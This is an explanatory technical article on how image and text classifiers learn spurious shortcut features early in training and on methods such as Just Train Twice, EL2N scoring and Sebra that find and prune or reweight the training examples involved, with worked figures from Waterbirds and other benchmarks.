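# Finding training examples that teach shortcuts early in training, and pruning or down-weighting them

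## Shortcuts, groups and the two-stage remedy

An image classifier is a neural network that learns to label pictures from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled. There is often more than one way to get those labels right. If almost every photograph of a gull also shows water, a network can learn to recognise the water and ignore the gull, and it will then mislabel a gull standing in a field. Researchers call the water a shortcut, or a spurious feature. One family of methods counters shortcuts by removing the training examples that teach them or giving those examples less weight. To infer which examples those are, the methods score every training example by how the network handles it during the first few epochs, or passes through the training set.

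Most of the evidence comes from image collections in which the experimenters already know the shortcut because they planted or annotated it. The usual example is Waterbirds, where the task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from one set of photographs onto water backgrounds (ocean or natural lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, 2024).

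The bird is the core feature here because it defines the class and stays predictive when the backgrounds change. The background is the shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Which feature counts as the shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if someone wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. This shortcut reflects the world, since waterbirds do live near water, but others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

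An aligned example carries the shortcut that goes with its own label. A conflicting example lacks that shortcut or carries one that goes with another class. Waterbirds has 4,555 aligned training images and 240 conflicting ones. Many papers use the terms "majority" and "minority" instead, which fit Waterbirds but are misleading when only a small part of a class carries the shortcut. Each combination of class and shortcut is a group, and group labels record which group each image belongs to. These labels take a lot of work to collect, because somebody has to know that the shortcut exists and then check each image for it.

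Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the training set:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f(x_i) is the network's output for image i, y_i is the image's label, and the loss ℓ grows as the output gets further from the label. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms in the sum.

Average accuracy can hide this problem too. A classifier that used only the background, and predicted "waterbird" whenever it contained water, would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95.0%) correctly but get all 240 conflicting images wrong. Real networks are less extreme. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and measured its test accuracy for each group.

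| Group | Kind | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 72.6% |

The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough rare cases to measure, and the convention is to weight the group results back by the training counts. That gives

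(3,498 × 0.993 + 1,057 × 0.963 + 184 × 0.733 + 56 × 0.726) / 4,795 = 0.973

or 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. If the network had failed on every single waterbird on land, the average would still have been 96.5%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy as well, meaning the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Here it is 72.6%.

Longer training does not fix this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, until it correctly labelled the training images in all four groups. Its average test accuracy was again 97.3%, and its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning enough from them to recognise new ones.

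### Just Train Twice

If every training example had a group label, one could simply give more weight to the examples that conflict with the shortcut. Just Train Twice (Liu et al.) has become the standard method when the training set lacks these labels. It uses one model to find the examples that need more weight, then trains a second model with those examples upweighted. The steps below use the settings chosen for Waterbirds.

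1. Train a network in the ordinary way, with a strong penalty on large parameters, and stop after 60 epochs.
2. Run this network over the training set and collect every image it mislabels. These images form the error set, E.
3. Build a new training set that contains 100 copies of each image in E and one copy of every other image.
4. Train a second network on the enlarged set in the ordinary way. This is the final model.

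The copying amounts to minimising λ Σ_E ℓ + Σ_rest ℓ with λ = 100. The procedure relies on the observation that a network with limited capacity to memorise will fit the groups where the shortcut works and fail on the others. The first model must stop training before it gets every example right, because otherwise E would be empty. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when the first model stopped training between 40 and 60 epochs, and worse when it stopped much earlier or later.

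Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. A method that uses group labels throughout training to minimise the worst group's loss reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy.

The error set is imprecise, though. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The figures for the other groups imply that about half of it was waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the reason, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. The aligned images still helped. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, whereas replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. For this method on this dataset, the mix of groups therefore matters much more than the choice of individual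 images.

The pipeline still needs group labels on a validation set, a separate collection of images used to choose settings such as the stopping epoch and λ. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than ordinary training achieves when its settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy. The labelled set can be small. With 119 images, worst-group accuracy reached 86.9%, although half that number gave only 76.0%. The second run also takes more computing time, because 100 copies of the error set make each epoch roughly six times as long.

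### Acting in the first epochs

A network relies on the background long before epoch 60. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after one epoch, the network had 93.8% average test accuracy and 6.7% on the worst group. Those figures are close to the 95% and 0% of the imaginary classifier that looks only at the background. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and for a short while the shortcut is most of what they have learned.

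Early methods record how the network treats each training example in the first epochs of a run, turn the record into an early score (a number or a cluster for each example), and use it to change what the network trains on from then on. Yang and colleagues, for instance, cluster the Waterbirds examples after epoch 2, then sample less often from the large clusters and more often from the small ones. The networks in most of these experiments have already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so the first epoch is the first epoch of adaptation to the new task. Yang and colleagues found that the clusters formed somewhat later in a network that started from random parameters. Early methods overlap with the two-stage approach, since Just Train Twice also stops its first model after one epoch on some datasets. On those datasets, it differs from early methods by starting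 a second run on an enlarged training set.

Once a method has its scores, it can change the training objective in several ways. Write the objective as Σ w_i ℓ_i, with a weight w_i for each example. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Up-weighting raises the weight of chosen examples, as Just Train Twice does by copying. Down-weighting makes examples count less, through a smaller weight in the loss or a lower probability of selection. Pruning sets the weight to zero by deleting the example from the dataset. (The same word also describes deleting parameters from a network, which is a different operation.)

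Only the ratios between the weights affect where the minimum lies, so up-weighting and down-weighting can be equivalent. To give the aligned and conflicting images of Waterbirds equal total weight, one could assign a weight of 19 to each of the 240 conflicting images, or 1/19 to each of the 4,555 aligned ones. Pruning to the same balance would mean deleting 4,315 aligned images and training on the remaining 480. In practice, up-weighting by copying images lengthens every epoch, while changing the sampling probabilities does not. Unlike pruning, down-weighting still lets the network learn something about landbirds from every picture of one in a forest.

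These methods do not all target the same examples. On Waterbirds, the large clusters of Yang and colleagues correspond roughly to the aligned groups, so their method reduces the influence of aligned examples in general. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, remove only a small subset of the training data. They found that a network learns a shortcut mainly from a small number of the examples that contain it, those whose core feature is hard to learn. Their method leaves most of the other examples containing the shortcut in place.

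The difference matters because a high early score can mark either the examples that contradict a shortcut or the ones that teach it. Where a shortcut is strong, as on Waterbirds, the examples that look hard in the first epochs are largely the ones that conflict with it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that common scores there depend heavily on the background, whatever the bird looks like. Pruning the highest-scoring images would therefore remove landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which are the images that contradict the shortcut. Where a shortcut is weak and few examples carry it, the score depends more on the difficulty of the core feature, and pruning the hardest examples can remove the ones that teach the shortcut. Whether pruning the hardest examples helps thus depends on the strength of the shortcut,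 which a practitioner without group labels may not know.

### The other datasets

Five further datasets recur in this research. Four contain images and one contains text.

- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colour. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, each of five classes joins two digits (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), and 99.5% of a class's training images share one colour.
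- CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the shortcut, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Mulchandani and Kim set a different task on the same photographs: the network has to classify gender, and the shortcut is a pair of eyeglasses that appears on some of the men (10% in the basic version) and on none of the women.
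- UrbanCars has two shortcuts at once. Each image shows an urban or a country car against a background and beside a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), there are 8,000 training images, and the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore conflict with the class in only about 20 images. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on data like the training set and 20.0% on the worst group.
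- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") in the second sentence are the shortcut for contradiction.
- Hard ImageNet has 15 classes of photographs, each with a shortcut of its own, and some classes share one: pictures of skis and pictures of dog sleds both tend to show snow, trees and people. With this many classes a low worst-group accuracy may only mean that one class is difficult, so Mulchandani and Kim count how often the network labels a dog sled as a ski.

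## Why networks learn shortcuts first

Tracking the loss on a training image shows when the network learns to handle that image. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) plotted the loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples during ordinary training. The loss on aligned examples fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero.

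The rise in loss on images of waterbirds on land matters more than the delay in learning them, because it shows that the network becomes confidently wrong about these images before it gets them right. A network that has learned nothing about two classes gives each a probability of about 0.5, so its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label) is about log 2, or 0.69. If the network were merely slow to learn about waterbirds on land, the loss on those images would stay near 0.69. Instead, the loss rises because the network is learning that land means "landbird" and gives the right label a lower probability. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

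This does not happen with every correlated feature. Nam and colleagues took two datasets in which each image has two attributes, and swapped which attribute was the task and which was the shortcut. One dataset was a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST. The other was Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects, each distorted in one of several ways. In the biased training sets, 99% of the images were aligned. The test sets contained every combination of the two attributes equally often.

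| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Distortion | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Object | Distortion | 22.72% | 80.00% |

The same correlation did a great deal of damage in one direction but almost none in the other, where the loss curves for aligned and conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues concluded that a correlated feature harms the network only when it is easier to learn than the task.

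That is plausible, but they used the damage itself to infer which attribute was easier. Predicting the damage requires a definition of "easier" that doesn't depend on the outcome.

### The first steps of training

Yang and colleagues supply one for a simplified setting. They write each training image as

x_i = v_c + v_s + ξ_i

where v_c is the core feature of class c, v_s is the shortcut and ξ_i is random noise. On Waterbirds, v_c would be the bird and v_s the land or water behind it. Each of these is a list of d numbers, and the feature vectors are all at right angles to one another. Every image in a class has exactly the same core feature. Let the label y_i be +1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird. A two-layer network turns each image into a single number f(x_i), and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between f(x_i) and y_i.

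The analysis rests on a theorem that Hu, Xiao, Adlam and Pennington published in 2020. They showed that a wide network of this kind starts out behaving almost exactly like a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Functions that combine several inputs in more complicated ways come later. Yang and colleagues use this to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output after t steps of training. Leaving out an error term that shrinks as d grows, their Theorem 4.1 reads:

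core feature: f(v_c) = c × (2ηζ²t / d) × ‖v_c‖² × n(c) / n

shortcut: f(v_s) = c × (2ηζ²t / d) × ‖v_s‖² × [n(c, s) − n(c′, s)] / n

The symbols are as follows.

- c is the label of the class, +1 or −1, and c′ is the other class.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
- ζ is the average slope of the network's activation function at its random starting point.
- ‖v‖ is the length of a feature vector, or its magnitude.
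- n is the number of training images, and n(c) is the number in class c.
- n(c, s) is the number of images in class c that carry the shortcut s, and n(c′, s) is the number in the other class that carry it.

The formulas hold with high probability for up to a constant times √(d^(1−a)/η) steps, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1/4.

The counts come from the weight updates early in training. At the start, the output is close to zero for every image, so the error on image i is about −y_i, and each step adds an amount proportional to (1/n) Σ y_i x_i to the weights of the linear model. The landbird's core feature appears in this sum once for each landbird, with a plus sign. Land appears with a plus sign for each landbird on land and a minus sign for each waterbird on land, so the conflicting images cancel part of the aligned images' contribution. The total added to the weights grows in proportion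 to t because the errors barely change while the outputs remain small.

On Waterbirds, the landbird term is 3,682/4,795 = 0.77 and the land term is (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72. Each term is multiplied by the squared magnitude of its feature, so land contributes more than the bird only if land's squared magnitude is at least 7% larger. The waterbird term is 1,113/4,795 = 0.23 and the water term is (1,057 − 184)/4,795 = 0.18, so water's squared magnitude must be about 27% larger. This difference is greater because the 184 landbirds on water cancel 17% of the waterbirds on water, while the 56 waterbirds on land cancel less than 2% of the landbirds on land.

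A shortcut cannot appear in more images of a class than the core feature, which appears in all of them, so correlation alone cannot make the network learn the shortcut first. The shortcut must also have a larger magnitude, which agrees with what Nam and colleagues saw when they swapped the attributes. The same arithmetic may explain why weak shortcuts behave differently. In the basic version of Mulchandani and Kim's eyeglasses task, only a tenth of one class has the shortcut, so the eyeglasses would need more than ten times the squared magnitude of the core feature to be learned faster in the first steps.

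### Separating the groups by their outputs

A shortcut can help find conflicting examples even if the network doesn't learn it ahead of the core feature. All landbirds share the same core feature in this model, so their outputs differ only because of the background and the noise. If land and water have the same magnitude, land raises the output by 0.72‖v_s‖² and water lowers it by 0.18‖v_s‖², in units of 2ηζ²t/d. The background therefore separates the outputs of landbirds on land and landbirds on water by 0.90‖v_s‖², and it separates the two groups of waterbirds by the same amount.

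Corollary 4.2 of Yang and colleagues is a more conservative version of this. If every large group has at least K images and every small group has at most k, the outputs of the two groups within a class differ by at least 2‖v_s‖²(K − k)/n, apart from noise. This holds for all but a small fraction of the images, and the fraction shrinks as d grows. On Waterbirds, K is 1,057 and k is 184, so the gap is at least 0.36‖v_s‖², apart from noise. The coefficient is lower than 0.90 because the corollary uses only the smallest of the large groups and the largest of the small ones.

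In their discussion, Yang and colleagues say that the shortcut should also have a higher magnitude than the core feature. The inequality requires only that the gap be large compared with the noise, since the core feature's contribution is the same throughout the class and cancels out. Clustering the outputs within each class, as Yang and colleagues do, therefore has an advantage over collecting the images that the network misclassifies, as Just Train Twice does, because a conflicting image can have an unusual output for its class and still be classified correctly.

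### When the linear model has settled

After a number of steps proportional to d log d / η, the linear model reaches its best fit, and the network starts to learn more complicated functions. What matters at that point is how noisy each feature is. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the spread of the noise in the direction of the feature. Their Theorem 4.3 covers balanced classes in which conflicting examples are a vanishing share of the data. For an aligned example, and again leaving out small error terms, it bounds the core feature's contribution to the output:

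|f(v_c)| ≤ √2 × R_s / R_c

Here R_s is the ratio for the shortcut and R_c the ratio for the core feature.

The proof compares the best linear model with one that uses only the shortcut. On aligned examples, either feature alone gives the right label, so the shortcut-only model's loss comes only from noise and is at most R_s². The best model's loss cannot be higher than that. But any use of the core feature brings in that feature's noise, which adds R_c² f(v_c)²/2 to the loss. This term must therefore be at most R_s², which gives the bound.

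The target output is +1 or −1. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most 0.14, and the shortcut has to supply nearly all the rest. If the shortcut's ratio is more than about 0.7 of the core feature's, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out very little. Coloured digits fit the first case well, because the colour assigned to a class hardly varies and handwriting varies a lot.

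Experiments with real networks show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on Coloured MNIST and found that up to epoch 2 its output depended almost entirely on colour. On Waterbirds, they found that a trained network gave nearly the same output for the background alone as for the whole picture, but a very different output for the bird alone. Fazla and Hashemi ran a similar test on a ResNet-50 during training, using pictures of landbirds on land, and found that the output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. Separating the bird from its background may account for some of the difference, because a bird with nothing around it is unlike anything in the training set.

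Once the shortcut has brought the loss on the aligned examples close to zero, training on them changes the network very little. Yang and colleagues argue that the shortcut's contribution therefore lasts throughout training, while the more complicated functions the network learns later overfit the few conflicting examples. This would explain the low worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found after 300 epochs.

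### A condition on the strength of the shortcut

Two papers from June 2026 take the theory further. Fazla and Hashemi derive a single condition for the loss curves that Nam and colleagues observed. Let α be the share of training examples that are aligned, β_s the strength of the shortcut and β_c the strength of the core feature. The condition is

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. The condition comes from how the two features change an example's margin, which is its label multiplied by the network's output and is positive when the network is right. At the start of training, the core feature raises every margin at a rate of β_c/2. The shortcut raises the margins of aligned examples at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2 and lowers those of conflicting examples at the same rate. Aligned examples therefore always improve at first,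 while conflicting examples get worse if the shortcut's rate is higher than the core feature's, which is the condition. Averaged over random starting points, the margin begins at zero, where the loss is log 2. Under the condition, the loss at the average margin then falls below log 2 for aligned examples and rises above it for conflicting ones.

On Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.90, and the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature. This lies between the 7% and 27% from Theorem 4.1 because strength here corresponds to squared magnitude, and because Fazla and Hashemi treat land and water as opposite values of one feature, which pools the two classes. The pooled value is (3,442 + 873)/4,795, which is again 0.90. The required advantage rises steeply as the correlation weakens. The shortcut must be twice as strong as the core feature when 75% of examples are aligned, and five times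 as strong when 60% are.

A second version of the model lets the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature vary between examples. The loss on a conflicting example then rises at first only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its core feature. For example, the loss could fall from the first step on an image of a waterbird in full view against a few blurred trees, but rise on an image of a half-hidden waterbird in a dense forest. So even in this idealised model, early loss does not perfectly separate aligned examples from conflicting ones.

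The theorem guarantees that the losses move apart for some period after training starts, but it gives no lower bound on the length of that period. Fazla and Hashemi assume that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut, and that the network is effectively infinitely wide. In that limit, training changes the output without changing the features the network computes from its input.

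### A shortcut to a problem that no linear model can solve

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop that last assumption and study a network that learns its features, though only on one specific problem. Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so a linear model cannot learn the rule. The third entry is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. The shortcut has the same magnitude as every other entry, but it is easier to learn because the network can use it without combining it with another entry.

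The network has two layers and trains on fresh examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide its training into three phases.

1. Phase Ia is very short. Each neuron has a weight on the shortcut and a second weight that carries its result to the output, and by the end of this phase the two have the same sign in every neuron.
2. In Phase Ib the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR features also grow, at a similar rate relative to their size, but the shortcut has a much larger head start. When the phase ends, the network predicts from the shortcut alone on nearly all inputs.
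3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The shortcut's growth slows because the network already fits the aligned examples. Examples that the network fits well have little influence on further training, and the conflicting ones are too few to make up for it, so the XOR features hardly grow at all.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even though the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

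The second half of the proof requires the share λ of conflicting examples to be much smaller than 1/log d, so these examples must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. Phases Ia and Ib do not need this condition, so the proof that the network learns the shortcut first also holds for a fixed share. Only the conclusion that the network stays dependent on the shortcut requires such an extreme correlation. The 5% share of conflicting images in Waterbirds doesn't show which case applies, because the condition concerns how λ changes with d, and a single dataset has only one value of each.

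When the share λ of examples that conflict with the shortcut is fixed, the evidence so far suggests that the network does eventually learn the XOR rule. In simulations with 100 entries and ten neurons, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank when λ was large enough, though the network did not entirely lose the shortcut. Several neurons learned the XOR rule at around step 500. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and support it with a calculation for a single idealised neuron, in which the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so the network would eventually learn the rule in both cases but would take more than three times as long in the second.

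The two June papers agree about early training but explain different things. Fazla and Hashemi's condition covers shortcuts of any strength and any degree of correlation, but it takes the strengths as given. Nobody can measure β_s and β_c for a photograph of a gull, so the condition is useful for reasoning about a dataset but not as a test. The XOR result explains where one kind of advantage comes from, but it applies only to a single artificial task.

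### When the stages overlap

In all of these results, the network learns the shortcut clearly before the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built datasets where this need not happen. Their inputs also consist of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some entries, and the shortcut is a simpler function of other entries.

In one type of dataset, the shortcut and the core feature are both parities, meaning products of several entries. A network that has found all but one of a parity's entries can still only guess its value. When the two features agreed in 90% of examples, the network learned a four-entry shortcut first and a ten-entry core feature much later.

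The other type uses staircase functions, which take the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + .... Each term is partly informative and helps the network find the next. Here the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. A long staircase is complex overall, but its first terms are as simple as those of a short one. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data than parities, because staircase training curves look more like those of real datasets.

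Methods that look for conflicting examples early in training had trouble with two hard datasets. Qiu and colleagues paused training after every epoch, applied Just Train Twice and the clustering method of Yang and colleagues, and compared the examples each method picked out with the true conflicting ones. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. The methods found the conflicting examples on parities, Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds. But the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch on a hard staircase dataset and on a hard image dataset, in which each picture joins a cat or dog (the core feature) to a truck or car (the shortcut). Upsampling the best set of examples found at any epoch and training again gave worst-group accuracies of 42% and 53%, when guessing would give 50%.

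The model behind Corollary 4.2 helps to explain the failure. It gives every example in a class the same core feature, so only the shortcut and noise can separate their outputs. When the core feature is a staircase, its first steps predict the label for some examples in a class but not others. The early outputs then reflect differences in both the core feature and the shortcut, and so do clusters of those outputs.

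Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are biased because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features. The objection is serious because most of the evidence for methods that identify shortcut examples early in training comes from those benchmarks. It doesn't undermine the results on Waterbirds, but those results are weak evidence that the methods would work on a dataset whose shortcut is nearly as hard to learn as the task.

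Even an overlapping shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues show that once part of a network makes the best possible use of the shortcut, the training signal for the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) times its normal size, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut and the core feature agree. When p = 0.95, the signal is 19% of normal. In their experiments, the delay was small until p reached about 0.8 and grew sharply after that. Strong shortcuts also remained in the network after it had learned the core feature, while weak ones (p around 0.6) faded.

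### Where real networks depart from the theory

Every theorem above assumes that training starts from random parameters, whereas most of the experiments use networks pretrained on ImageNet. This may be the most important difference between the theorems and the experiments. Qiu and colleagues report that pretrained networks often have a good representation of the core feature before they are trained on the new task, and that they resist shortcuts better. A ResNet-50 that starts from random parameters never learns to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. A pretrained network can already tell many birds apart, so for it, "learning the shortcut first" must mean something closer to using the background first.

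Theorem 4.1 also requires more training examples than each input has entries. Fazla and Hashemi give the input dimension of the images in their experiments as around 50,000, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. The theorem further requires that any two images be nearly at right angles and that no single direction account for much of the variation in the data. Together, these requirements mean that the bird and the background make up only a tiny part of each image's squared length, and the rest is noise. In a photograph, however, the background often fills most of the frame.

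Fazla and Hashemi's assumption that separate parts of the network handle the two features holds up better. Qiu and colleagues looked for such parts in the last layer of networks trained on images. On Waterbirds, they found 135 neurons that mattered for recognising the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 for both. Removing the shared neurons lowered the score for the bird from 0.834 to 0.779, so they did contribute to recognising it.

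In text, the two features may not be separable even in principle. Deleting "never" from a MultiNLI sentence removes the shortcut, but it also changes the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct label. Qiu and colleagues found that the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly on all the real datasets they tested.

The XOR proof also assumes that the network never sees the same example twice. Real networks go through the same few thousand images many times and can memorise the ones that conflict with the shortcut. Examples have to be scored before that happens, but scoring can also come too early. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the end of Phase Ib is the earliest useful moment to stop the first model in Just Train Twice, because before then its mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut. Their theorem, like those of Yang and colleagues, gives the length of each phase only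 up to an unknown constant, so practitioners cannot use it to work out the epoch at which Phase Ib ends.

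## How examples are scored in the first epochs

A scoring method runs a partly trained network over every training image and records the probability the network gives to each class. Most early scores combine these probabilities with the labels, and differ mainly in the formula and in whether they use one epoch or several. Researchers designed several of these scores for other purposes, such as shrinking a dataset or finding memorised examples, and later applied them to shortcuts.

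### EL2N and the gradient norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to know which training examples a network could do without. In each step of training, an example (x, y) changes the network's parameters w in proportion to its gradient:

g_t(x, y) = ∇_w ℓ(p(w_t, x), y)

Here p(w_t, x) is the list of class probabilities after t steps. Leaving the example out of a step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example, but by no more than a constant times the length of g_t. The constant is the same whichever example one leaves out, so the length of the gradient ranks examples by the most they could matter at that moment. The average length is the GraNd (gradient norm) score:

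GraNd_t(x, y) = E ‖g_t(x, y)‖

E is the average over networks trained from different random starting points, with the examples in a different order each time. The bound is only an upper limit on influence, so an example with a low score cannot have much influence. An example with a high score may also have little, because other examples' gradients can cancel its own.

A separate gradient for every image is expensive to compute, so Paul and colleagues also derived a cheaper approximation. By the chain rule, the gradient equals Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ψ_k, where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and ψ_k is the gradient of the network's raw output for class k. Suppose the ψ_k are roughly at right angles to one another and have about the same length for every image. Then the length of the whole sum is proportional to the length of the error vector p − y, which gives the EL2N score:

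EL2N_t(x, y) = E ‖p(w_t, x) − y‖ = E √( Σ_k (p_k − y_k)² )

With two classes, the score from a single network is √2 × (1 − q), where q is the probability of the labelled class, so it ranges from 0 to 1.41. With more classes, the score also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability. If q is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the score is 1.13 when the other 0.8 all goes to one wrong class and 0.84 when it is spread evenly over the other nine. The score is therefore higher when the network confidently picks one wrong class, as it does when a shortcut misleads it.

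Paul and colleagues tested the scores on randomly initialized networks trained for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they computed EL2N within the first 20 epochs and deleted the lower-scoring half of the training set. New networks trained on the remaining half were as accurate as networks trained on the full set. EL2N worked somewhat better than the gradient norm it approximates.

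Each score was the mean of ten runs, and pruning with scores from a single run worked less well. Ten runs of 20 epochs add up to as much training as one full run of 200, so scoring examples early does not necessarily save compute. One way to avoid the extra training is to reuse networks from a search for good training settings. Paul and colleagues averaged scores over nine such networks, each with different settings, and the scores worked just as well.

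### Misclassification and accumulated loss

Just Train Twice uses the same probabilities only to check whether the network misclassifies each example. With two classes, this happens when q is below 0.5, which is equivalent to an EL2N score above 0.71 from that one network. The test doesn't require choosing how many examples to select, but it treats an image at q = 0.49 the same as one at q = 0.01.

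Accumulated loss uses the whole history of an example instead of one moment:

CSL(x, y) = (1/T) × Σ_t ℓ(f_t(x), y), for t = 1 to T

where f_t is the network after epoch t. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, introduced it as a substitute for a measure of memorisation that Feldman defined in 2020: how much likelier a network is to get an example right when that example is in its training set. Measuring this directly means retraining without the example, and doing so for every example. Accumulated loss costs almost nothing, because training computes the losses anyway. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* describes a variant that accumulates the gradient with respect to the input, and points out that accumulating evens out the fluctuations between epochs.

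Ravikumar and colleagues add up each example's loss over the entire run. Stopping the sum early gives an early score. Fazla and Hashemi do this with a network that they train to rely on the shortcut, and they train it for a tenth of the usual number of epochs.

Scores from the first epochs may not indicate what the network will eventually memorise, though they can still be useful. When Paul and colleagues compared EL2N at epoch 20 with published memorisation values for 1,015 images, the two did not appear to be correlated.

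Other pruning scores need a longer record of training. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Dynamic Uncertainty, which uses the standard deviation of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, recorded at every epoch.

### Sebra's ranking

All of these scores are measured without changing how the network is trained. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), designed for datasets with several shortcuts, changes the training to make the order in which the network learns examples more informative. On UrbanCars, an ordinary network learns the background first, but then learns the second object and the car at about the same time, so the order doesn't separate those two. Sebra removes images from training once the network has learned them, which forces the network to use other features to classify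 the rest.

Every image starts out active. Each epoch then has five steps.

1. Run the network over the active images and read off q, the probability of the correct label, for each.
2. Count an image as learned if its q is above a threshold (0.75 on UrbanCars).
3. Add the newly learned images to the end of the ranking, those with the highest q first, and stop training on them for good.
4. Give each remaining image a weight of q^(1/β), where β is a setting.
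5. Train on the remaining images with these weights.

The images in each class are ranked from those with the most shortcuts to those with the fewest, and images that never pass the threshold come last.

Step 4 favours the images that the network already finds easier, while most remedies for shortcuts do the opposite. It does this because, in ordinary training, the images the network gets most wrong have the largest effect on its updates. With two classes, an image's effect is proportional to 1 − q, so an image at q = 0.1 has 1.8 times the effect of one at q = 0.5. If β is 1, the weighted effect is proportional to q(1 − q), and the image at 0.5 has 2.8 times the effect of the one at 0.1. The network can then finish learning one shortcut before the conflicting images move it towards another feature.

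Kappiyath and colleagues compared the ranking with the order expected from the shortcut labels: images with both shortcuts first, then those with only the stronger one, then only the weaker one, then neither. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

| Ranking on UrbanCars | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Epoch at which q passes a threshold in ordinary training | 0.12 |
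| The same, but removing learned images | 0.79 |
| Sebra (removing and weighting) | 0.85 |

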